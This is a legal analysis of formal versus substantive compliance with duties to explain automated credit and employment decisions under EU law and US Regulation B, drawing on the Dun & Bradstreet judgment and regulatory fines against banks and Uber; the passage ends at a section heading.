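# Formal and substantive compliance with duties to explain automated decisions

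## What must organisations explain about automated decisions, and why?

An explanation duty is a legal obligation to tell someone how or why an automated system contributed to a decision. These duties cover decisions about credit, work, housing, insurance and public benefits. The best-known American duty dates from the 1970s, and one of the newest in Europe began to apply on 20 November 2026. An organisation complies formally when it does what the duty's wording requires, such as sending a notice that gives reasons. It complies substantively when the explanation achieves the duty's purpose. Telling the two apart requires knowing both the wording and the purpose, and the example of a refused loan illustrates most of each.

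Marta, an invented applicant, is 55 and lives in the European Union. In December 2026 she asks her bank for an unsecured loan of €12,000 to replace a car. The bank scores applicants with a system it bought from a software company. Marta gets 540 points, below the bank's threshold of 580. A loan officer sees the score on a screen and signs the refusal. Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and Marta is the affected person.

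### What a refused applicant can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 13 obliges the bank to inform Marta, unprompted, when it collects data from her. Article 14 extends this duty to data the bank gets from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 lets her ask for the same information later. All three articles use the same wording, as Górski notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), a study of EU law on credit scoring. The bank must disclose that automated decision-making takes place and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her.

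A privacy notice that Marta receives when she fills in the form can only describe the system in general, because no decision exists yet. A request under Article 15 comes after she has been refused, when there is a decision to explain. The Court of Justice confirmed in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment that the article gives a genuine right to an explanation of the particular decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may still make such decisions where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the customer has explicitly consented. Where it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 rather than in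 Article 22 itself. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.

The word "solely" is a difficulty for Marta because her bank can point to the loan officer's signature and argue that a human being decided. The Court of Justice limited that argument in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Górski recounts, an agency's score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank has a stronger argument if it runs the scoring system itself and an officer really does weigh each file, though an applicant can hardly tell how much weighing the officer does.

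For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, removes most of this difficulty. It applies where the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, which is a much lower threshold, so it applies whether or not an officer signs the decision. Marta can ask the bank for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the bank to review both the assessment and the refusal. Her claim rests on national law, because a directive requires member states to legislate and does not by itself bind a private bank. The directive covers only consumers, excludes mortgages, and for most loans applies only up to €100,000.

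None of these texts defines "logic". Górski lists what a lender might disclose under that term: only the fact that it used an AI system, the categories of data and their usual weight, the reasons for a particular result, or the full set of formulas. Most of these could fit the wording, but very few would help Marta.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. This adverse action notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. The lender must give the specific, principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant fell short of its qualifying score. The duty applies whether or not the decision was solely automated.

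Under the official commentary to Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without explaining that she moved too recently. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An American applicant can therefore expect an explanation, but it may be only a list of four noun phrases. Some states have begun to add their own duties, including Colorado with a 2026 law.

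### Two articles of the AI Act that people confuse

Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act bind different organisations for the benefit of different people. Both concern making a system's output understandable, and commentators often conflate them.

Article 13 governs the relation between the software company (the provider) and the bank (the deployer). A provider must design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. Where applicable, those instructions must cover the system's capacity to produce information relevant to explaining its output. Marta has no claim under Article 13, so she cannot demand the instructions, and the provider does not have to write to her. The article matters to her indirectly, because the bank cannot easily explain a score if the provider never gave it the means.

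The difference also affects enforcement. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, tie conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale, to Section 2 of Chapter III, which includes Article 13 but not Article 86. A scoring system could therefore pass its assessment without anyone reading the letters that a bank sends to refused customers.

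Article 86 can entitle Marta to an explanation from the bank, which is the deployer. According to the consolidated wording in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the bank must have based its decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on Marta, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

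The list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The Act's duty to explain is not limited to "solely" automated decisions. The system would also stay on the list if a loan officer were involved, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*.

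Article 86(3) narrows what otherwise looks like the broadest of the European rights, by confining it to cases where EU law does not already provide the right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, reads this to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right applies. Górski applies the same reasoning to the Consumer Credit Directive and concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring.

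That is very nearly right for Marta. The paragraph's wording, "only to the extent", suggests that the right it limits still applies where the other right is narrower. One could argue that the AI system's role in the procedure includes what the officer did with the score, which an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment might omit. But the difference is small, and Marta would gain little by fighting over it.

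Article 86 of the AI Act would help other people more. A sole trader who wants a business loan is not a consumer under the directive, and if a loan officer really weighs the application, the decision is not "solely" automated, so the GDPR right does not apply either. A job applicant is in much the same position if a recruiter reads an automated ranking and then decides. Article 86 is the only one of these EU rights to an explanation that plainly fits such cases. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, describes the article as standing in the shadow of its GDPR equivalent. That is fair for solely automated decisions, but it understates the article's value when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 also gives way to the other rights without displacing them, since the AI Act leaves both the GDPR and EU consumer law unchanged.

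### Which duties apply in December 2026

The GDPR, the Consumer Credit Directive and the American notice requirement all apply. The GDPR's existing wording still applies because a companion proposal to amend it was before the European Parliament as of August 2026, according to Kowalski.

Article 13 of the AI Act does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Late technical standards were one of the main reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

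On the face of the amended text, the right in Article 86 has applied for four months. Many summaries say that "the high-risk rules" now wait until December 2027, which could suggest that Article 86 waits too, but it is in Chapter IX, on remedies, outside the three postponed sections. The omnibus neither rewrote Article 86 nor gave it a date of its own, so the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 governs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the omnibus left that date unchanged except for provisions with specific dates. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide, had given the same date for Article 86 before the amendment.

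It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. One objection is that Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, belongs to Section 1, which has been postponed until December 2027. On this view, no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 applies to none. The counterargument is that Annex III identifies the systems well enough without Article 6, and that legislators could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to postpone it.

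Article 111(2), the transitional rule, is a harder problem. As amended, it applies the Regulation to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from then on. "Operators" includes deployers, and "this Regulation" means all of it except the prohibited practices. Marta's bank already uses its scoring system, so on a literal reading the rule exempts the bank from Article 86 both now and after December 2027, unless the system's design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. While the omnibus was still under negotiation, Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* described this lack of retroactive effect as a structural gap.

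There is a decent argument against the literal reading. The recital that explains the grace period in the European Union's amending regulation is about products, and its rationale is that a design already on the market may stay there unchanged without new requirements or certificates. That reasoning suits rules on how to build a system but applies poorly to a duty to answer a customer's letter. Under the literal reading, Article 86 would also formally apply for sixteen months without covering any system, since any system in service during that period is in service before it ends. Courts tend to avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. Still, the wording is fairly plain, and a deployer that refuses an Article 86 request in December 2026 has a respectable case.

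The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives no date for Article 86. It describes enforcement from August 2026 as covering general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency rules and AI literacy. Deployers' separate duty under Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system does not apply until December 2027, so before then many people who might invoke Article 86 will not know that such a system was used.

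| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Trigger | Core wording | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13–14 | Bank to applicant, unasked | Solely automated decision with significant effects | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Applies |
| GDPR Article 15 | Bank to applicant, on request | As above | As above | Applies |
| GDPR Article 22 | Bank to applicant | As above | Human intervention, a say, and a way to contest | Applies |
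| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer, on request | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | "clear and comprehensible explanation" | Applies since 20 November, through national law |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Supply of a high-risk system | Output that deployers can interpret | Waits until 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to affected person, on request | Decision based on output of an Annex III system | "clear and meaningful explanations" | Applies since 2 August; reach over existing systems doubtful |
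| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | US lender to applicant | Refusal or worsening of credit, by any method | Specific, principal reasons | Applies |

### What the explanation is for

A test of substance needs purposes to test against. Four recur in the legal texts and in the writing about them.

The most obvious purpose of an explanation is understanding. After reading the bank's letter, Marta should be able to say in her own words why it refused her. Each of the European duties to the affected person reflects this purpose in words like "meaningful", "clear" or "comprehensible". Those words describe an effect on the reader, which the sender cannot guarantee just by including certain information.

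Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for its reversal. Suppose the bank's data show €6,400 owing on three credit cards, but Marta closed one of them in 2024. She can object only if the explanation shows her the figure. This purpose has firm legal support, since Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 18(8) of the directive both provide for a challenge. BEUC, an advocacy group, adds that the Court of Justice links the GDPR explanation to the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the explanation must be detailed enough for the person to exercise her other rights. BEUC recommends the same standard for Article 86, so that people can use an explanation to complain to a market surveillance authority, but the text of Article 86 does not spell this out.

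Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time, such as paying down a card balance. Its legal basis is weaker in Europe than in the United States. None of the EU provisions entitles people to advice on how to succeed, although Górski argues that an explanation the consumer cannot act on leaves the right inoperative. American legislators already had recourse in mind in 1976, when Congress added the notice requirement. The Senate committee behind the bill expected refused applicants to learn where their credit standing fell short.

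The same committee also expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves. This reflects the remaining purpose of explanation, which is to let others detect error or discrimination, and it does not depend on Marta doing anything. A regulator, court, journalist or consumer organisation may see a pattern across a thousand letters that no recipient could see in just one. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on the general principle that what a person needs to see depends on the underlying right. People need to see the errors to use a right to correction, and the factors behind the decision to use a right against discrimination. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another, so anyone judging whether it is "meaningful" has to say for which purpose.

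### Three kinds of explanation

Organisations can explain Marta's 540 points in several ways, and the law rarely prescribes one.

Feature attribution assigns each input a contribution to the result. Suppose the average applicant scores 610 and Marta scores 70 points less. The method divides that gap among her inputs: card balances −38, age −22, a short time at her address −17, income +7. SHAP, one of the two common methods, adds the inputs to the calculation one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score when each input is added. The contributions sum exactly to the gap, so f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where f(x) is her score, φ₀ is the average score and each other φ is one input's contribution. LIME, the other common method, makes many slight variations of her data, records the resulting scores and fits a simple model to them, whose weights serve as the explanation.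 Both methods explain her individual score. A bank might instead send the weights that its system uses across all applicants, but these can mislead. In an example from Górski, income carries half the weight overall, while credit history decides the particular application.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Marta's might read, "Had your card balances been €1,500, we would have approved the loan." The method looks for the point x′ closest to her actual data x for which f(x′) reaches 580. There are usually several such points, and someone has to choose which to report. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved an otherwise identical person aged 50 or under. The applicant cannot become younger, so the explanation offers no recourse, though it may be excellent evidence for a discrimination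 claim. The card-balance explanation gives Marta something she can act on, but no grounds to object unless the figure is wrong.

A narrative explanation is written in ordinary prose, now usually by a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The model may work from attribution figures, a counterfactual or the case file. Most applicants would choose prose, and it can convey things that a list of weights cannot. Górski argues that consumers need a justification in any case, meaning the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, joined by an argument they can follow. But prose can read well even when it doesn't accurately reflect how the score was produced. Marta's letter might truthfully tell her that her card balances are high for her income and that she has lived at her address for only a short time, but leave out her age, which lowered her score more than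 the address did.

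## Can an organisation obey the letter of an explanation duty and defeat its purpose?

A clerk with a checklist would approve the letter that leaves out Marta's age. It gives reasons, and every sentence in it is true, but a lawyer who suspected age discrimination would find nothing in it to support that suspicion.

Formal compliance means following the wording of a duty, and substantive compliance means achieving its purpose. An outsider can usually check formal compliance without understanding the decision, for example by confirming that a bank's notice arrived in time and contains a passage presented as the reasons. Substantive compliance is harder to judge. No bank can guarantee that a customer will read the notice, so the fair test is what the explanation would enable an ordinary, attentive reader to do. Neither term means "lawful", because an explanation's lawfulness depends on how much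 of the purpose the legislature wrote into the wording, and duties differ a good deal in this.

One objection to distinguishing formal from substantive compliance is that, if the law requires "meaningful" information, an empty explanation breaches its wording as well as its purpose. The leading European case mostly supports this objection, but it also shows that the objection may do little to help the person who received the empty explanation.

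### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) of 27 February 2025, sets out what followed.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from adding to what it had already told her. It had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let CK understand how the agency had arrived at her score, and that the agency had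 breached Article 15 of the GDPR or had at least failed to justify disclosing no more.

That decision, which found the agency's explanation inadequate, became final and binding, and CK asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to enforce it. The city refused because it considered that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had sent her nothing new since losing.

She challenged the refusal before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to work out what exactly the agency owed her. The court appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

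- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency gave CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

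The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score CK received suggested very good credit standing, but her actual profile classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court reasoned that if she had no way to verify an explanation, any organisation could send an incorrect one and the right would be useless. In February 2022 it referred the case to the Court of Justice.

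### What the Court required

The Court started with the word "meaningful" and found that its equivalents differ across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese texts call for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish for important information. The English and German words can refer both to how intelligible the information is and to how valuable it is. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary, which makes the standard demanding.

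The Court then reasoned that, where a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of the information is to enable the person to use her rights under Article 22 to express her point of view and to contest the decision. She cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. The Court concluded that she can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the particular result.

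A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Suppose Marta's bank sent her an equation with three hundred coefficients. With enough patience she could recalculate her 540 points, but she could hardly tell which of her circumstances had counted against her. She would have just as much trouble finding the answer in a forty-page log of the processing. The Court added that a system's complexity does not relieve an organisation of the duty to explain it.

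The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had proposed as a way to inform people without exposing the inside of the system. The Court left open which variations an organisation must report, so Marta's bank could tell her the effect of different card balances without telling her what would have happened had she been 45.

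Another part of the judgment closes most of that gap by requiring that the explanation let the person understand which of her personal data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The corresponding English paragraph of the judgment omits those words, but the duty to describe the procedure also suggests that the explanation must cover this. If the GDPR right covers Marta's refusal, a letter that conceals the use of her age breaks the law.

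The Court also addressed CK's two contradictory profiles. If the agency had never given her the profile the operator relied on, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. The agency would then have to explain why that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result, because the difference is part of the logic involved.

Under the Court's ruling, an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must hand the material to the supervisory authority or a court. That body weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. It may restrict access, but it should not refuse all information. An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because a member state cannot fix the outcome of the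 weighing in advance.

### Three ways for form and substance to come apart

In CK's case, a breach looked like compliance. The objection about "meaningful" is legally correct here, because the agency's explanation was empty and therefore unlawful. But it looked like an explanation because it gave a result and a sentence about method, and that satisfied the City of Vienna. The judgment in Luxembourg came more than five years after the ruling against the agency, and it sent the dispute back to Vienna still unresolved.

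An explanation can be lawful and still achieve little. Consider an American applicant whose adverse action notice gives "length of residence" as the reason. The notice is specific and arrives on time, and it might prompt her to check whether the lender has the right address. But it doesn't tell her what length would have been enough or how much it mattered, and she can't complain that the lender withheld this information, since it had no duty to provide it.

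The same problem arises in European law with the general notices required by Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR. Wachter and colleagues collected legal commentary according to which an organisation can satisfy these articles by updating its privacy statement or emailing people a link to it. Such a notice might explain that a low credit rating can affect the available payment options. That is of some use to a person deciding whether to hand over her data, but not to a person who wants to contest a refusal.

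A useful explanation can also fail to meet a formal requirement. An American loan officer might write to a refused applicant six days after Regulation B's 30-day deadline, naming the two accounts that lowered her score, the balances on record and the balance that would have changed the outcome. The lender has broken the rule, but most applicants would prefer this letter to a list of short phrases sent on time. The deadline still matters because an applicant cannot correct her file or sensibly apply elsewhere while she waits.

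The Vienna expert's list is a harder example. If the agency had sent CK the formula, the values and the comparison scores without explanation, a statistician working for her could have checked whether the score was genuine, which a short, readable letter would not have allowed. The bare formula would still have failed the Court's test. Its unintelligibility would have been a real defect for CK, but little more than a formal one for her statistician.

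Precise rules and open standards fail in different ways. A precise rule lists in advance what an organisation must provide. A lender that provides every item has complied, and a court cannot fault it even if the resulting explanation is useless. Lawful but empty explanations are therefore the typical failure of precise rules. Precise rules are also the only kind that can make a good explanation a breach because it came six days late.

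An open standard such as "meaningful" makes an empty explanation unlawful, but someone has to notice that it is empty. The recipient is badly placed to do so. If she doesn't know that her age affected the decision, she won't object when the explanation omits it. A regulator with thousands of files is tempted to check only whether a letter was sent. So under an open standard, an organisation that wants to reveal little has good reason to send something that merely resembles an explanation, since it may never be challenged.

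Most duties mix the two kinds of drafting. Regulation B sets a deadline in days but requires "specific" reasons, and somebody has to judge what is specific.

### Symbolic and creative compliance

Sociologists of law described both patterns long before the debate about explaining algorithms. Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to study how employers responded to civil rights law. The law's principles were broad and often ambiguous, which left employers wide latitude to decide what compliance meant. They created visible structures such as equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. This was symbolic compliance, because the structures showed attention to the law but could leave much of what managers did unchanged. Edelman did not treat all such structures as shams, and some did change workplaces.

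In her later book *Working Law* (2016), she went further and argued that American judges had come to accept the presence of a policy or a grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. Organisations thereby helped determine the meaning of the law that was supposed to regulate them. The City of Vienna's response to CK looks like a small example of this, though a single case cannot establish a pattern.

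Edelman's employers profited from vague rules, but Doreen McBarnet, a British socio-legal scholar, found companies exploiting precise ones in finance and tax. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), she and Christopher Whelan called this creative compliance, meaning the use of legal rules to escape legal control without breaking them. Because the rules defined precisely what a balance sheet had to include, companies could see where the boundary lay and arranged their borrowing to fall just outside it.

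Creative compliance with an explanation duty may involve avoiding the duty altogether. A bank can have an employee review an automated score before refusing an applicant. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), Article 22 of the GDPR then does not apply, so long as the employee is not "rubber-stamping". The bank may also have good reasons for involving an employee that are unrelated to avoiding the duty.

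McBarnet and Whelan were wary of broad principles as a remedy, because businesses want certainty and press for guidance, which gradually turns the principle back into a set of rules. Something like this happened to "meaningful information about the logic involved". By 2017, according to the commentary in Wachter and colleagues, the phrase required little more than the categories of data, their source and their relevance. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal later asked only for aggregate weights, which apply across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. An organisation that followed this line could reasonably have thought its explanation lawful even though it did not cover the person's own result. *Dun & Bradstreet*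 reversed this narrowing, at least for Article 15.

Sources disagree about who wrote the paper cited for the exact terms "formal" and "substantive" compliance. Veldanda's *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models justify decisions, attributes the distinction to "Wachter et al.", citing a 2025 paper called *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* that it lists under Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. But the reference list of *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the same title and repository number under Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri. The University of Colorado's record of the paper, now a book chapter (2026), confirms that Kaminski and Malgieri wrote it.

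Veldanda's reference therefore names the wrong people and does not support crediting Wachter and her co-authors. If the distinction does appear in that paper, the credit belongs to Kaminski and Malgieri. The 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell instead sorts explanations by three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better result later. These aims help explain what substance consists of, but they do not distinguish two kinds of compliance.

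Veldanda also defines substantive compliance as giving an explanation that is "genuinely actionable" by the individual. This definition is a little narrow, because it leaves out an explanation that offers her no recourse but is evidence of discrimination.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski uses the term "regulatory fiction" for formal compliance with transparency requirements that has no substantive effect. He attributes the problem to the usual explanation methods, which engineers designed to help other engineers find faults in a model. A bank that passes the output on to a customer has disclosed real information, but in a form the customer can't use. He cites earlier research, some of it his own, in which lawyers read texts where the passages an AI system had found most relevant were marked, and were unsure how to interpret the markings. Tax lawyers likewise found such explanations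 quite unlike the facts and arguments they normally work with. This research is decent evidence that technical output confuses non-engineers, but weaker evidence about loan applicants, who would be reading a letter about their own finances rather than a marked-up legal text.

Górski's remedy rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge must give reasons based on the facts and the law, but she isn't expected to disclose the brain activity behind her decision. When she relies on an expert, she can't merely report that the expert has decided. Górski wants a bank that buys a score to justify its decision in the same way, including by explaining why it considers each kind of data relevant and how it used the resulting profile. He notes that the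 Berlin data protection authority has already required this sort of justification for automated decisions.

Górski does not discuss *Dun & Bradstreet*, but the judgment supports about half of his argument. Like him, the Court found that raw mathematics does not explain a decision to a lay reader, and it tied the content of the explanation to what the reader needs to do with it. But it did not allow organisations to give good reasons in place of the real ones. The words "actually applied" concern discovery, so organisations must explain how the system reached the result in question.

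The comparison with judges also has a weak point. A judge's reasons can be separate from her private thoughts because they have to justify the result by themselves, and an appeal court can overturn a judgment whose reasons don't support it. A bank is mostly free to refuse a loan, and under the Consumer Credit Directive the customer's request for review goes back to the bank, so it can easily give plausible reasons. The letter about Marta's card balances would be a respectable justification even though it hid her age.

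In his abstract, Górski asks for a legal justification in addition to the technical explanation, and on that reading the proposal is sound. In parts of his argument he goes further and would have the bank explain the surrounding procedure but not the model's inner workings, which would make regulatory fictions easier to write.

### Metikoš's case against the judgment

Metikoš (2025) argues in *A Procedural Sedative* that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment itself lets people contest decisions in name without equipping them to hold anyone accountable. Explanations may then calm people who have good reason to object. Research on procedural justice makes this plausible, since people can value a considerate procedure even when it has no influence on the outcome. *An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper, similarly calls these rights to explanation a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response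 to the mismatch between legal and machine reasoning.

Metikoš argues that the Court excluded technical information, including the formula, so the organisation alone generates and selects the explanation. This slightly overstates what the Court said. It held that the "mere communication" of a formula is not enough, which does not prevent an organisation from attaching one or a court from ordering it. But Metikoš is right in practice, because the judgment gives CK no clear right to insist on the formula, and an organisation with something to hide will not volunteer it.

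Metikoš's further claim that the GDPR provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation" is wrong if read literally. The agency must explain the principles "actually applied", so describing principles it did not apply does not meet the duty. The Court also expressly required the agency to account for the profile that contradicted what it had said.

The criticism is much stronger if it concerns proof. In September 2024 the Court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, proposed a test of verifiability. As AlgoSoc (2024) described it, people should be able to check objectively that the stated method and criteria lead to the result they received. The same analysis pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the demand for a short, simple text. The Advocate General suggested anonymised examples of similar cases as an aid, but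 other people's scores don't prove how the system produced a person's own score.

The judgment does not repeat that test. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must let CK determine that the decision was really based on it. The Court answered that the agency must explain what it "actually applied", and added that CK can check the accuracy of her personal data under the general right of access. She can therefore find out if the agency has the wrong address for her. But if the agency has the right address and misdescribes how it used it, she has no assured way of discovering this, even though she is entitled to a true explanation.

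Metikoš also argues that the trade-secret procedure invites delay, because it sends disputes to authorities that are already overworked. The Court set no deadline for the weighing, and CK's own history suggests that this concern is realistic. But the procedure should be compared with the earlier Austrian rule, which generally let an agency give the person nothing if it invoked a trade secret. The agency must now show the material to somebody who can order its release. This is slower than disclosure but much better than a refusal, provided that the authority has the time and expertise to understand what it receives.

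## How do organisations comply in form only, and how common is it?

Empty explanations usually come to light because the recipient already has reason to doubt the decision. CK, the woman in *Dun & Bradstreet*, had a score that suggested very good credit standing. The customers in the cases that led to fines in Berlin and Hamburg also had good credit records. An applicant with a middling record is more likely to assume a vague refusal is deserved, and has little reason to complain to a regulator. The published cases therefore show fairly well how organisations comply in form only, but they are a poor guide to how common this is.

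The cases also differ in how firmly a breach has been established. The two German companies accepted the findings against them. Uber is appealing a Dutch decision, and the American lender Earnest settled without admitting wrongdoing. Some German banks have sent refusals that explain nothing, but this may not have broken any law.

### General information in place of individual reasons

On 31 May 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 over one credit card application. The applicant gave his income, occupation and personal details in an online form. The bank's algorithm combined these with data from other sources and rejected him without any specific justification, according to *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP). He had a good credit score and a high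 regular income, so he doubted the result and asked the bank about it.

When a man asked a bank why it had rejected him, the bank answered with generic information about how credit scoring works, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2023). Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, describes the same conduct as a refusal to give him the reasons. The two accounts are compatible, because a general description of scoring does not explain why the bank rejected him.

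The authority found that the bank had breached the GDPR's principle of transparent processing (Article 5), right of access (Article 15) and safeguards for automated decisions (Article 22). In its view, the bank had a duty to give the applicant the main reasons for the rejection, including the data behind the decision, the deciding factors and the criteria for rejecting applicants.

NCPDP reports that the authority, when setting the fine, held the intentional design of the application and information process against the bank. So the generic reply was unlikely to be one clerk's mistake, and other rejected applicants who asked could have expected a similar one. According to the Berlin authority's announcement, the bank admitted the breach and had begun to change its procedures. This happened 21 months before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, at a time when some courts still accepted aggregate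 weights as an explanation.

### Inadequate answers to requests

The Hamburg case looks similar but involved several customers. A financial company had rejected their credit card applications by algorithm alone, despite their good credit standing. When they asked for reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them, according to *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report on fines by HmbBfDI, the city's data protection authority. The authority fined the company €492,000, which it accepted. The fine was lower because the company cooperated and put considerable effort into improving its process.

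The authority did not name the company or quote its replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the replies were generic, incomplete or wrong. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said the standard he applied was that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in terms they can understand. In the same nine months, the authority fined a retailer €195,000 for repeatedly answering customers' data protection requests late. The authority could establish that breach from dates alone, but it had to read the financial company's answers to find them inadequate.

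### People not told that software had decided

People don't ask for an explanation of an automated decision unless they know one was made. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for leaving drivers unaware that automated decisions had been made about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

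The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and had told drivers too little about such decisions, contrary to Article 13. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Rijo (2026) interprets the decision to mean that a message saying an account is inactive did not meet the duty to inform. Such a message has the form of a notice and tells the driver what happened, but it does not tell him that no human was involved. Without knowing that, he would be unlikely to think of invoking Article 22.

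Uber disputes much of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company maintains that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and points out that its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute a suspension.

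*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's deactivations. If that is correct, Uber's written policies resembled the grievance procedures that Edelman studied, which employers could point to whether or not they worked. If Uber is correct about permanent deactivation, the most serious part of the case fails, but the temporary suspensions and the poor information would remain. The courts have not yet decided.

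The size of the fine is a poor measure of the penalty for failing to inform people, because the authority calculated the total from Uber's turnover and has not published how much was for the missing information and how much for the automated decisions. An earlier fine of €10 million, from December 2023, is a better guide because it arose from the same drivers' complaint and concerned a failure to inform them.

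### Stock reasons on a form

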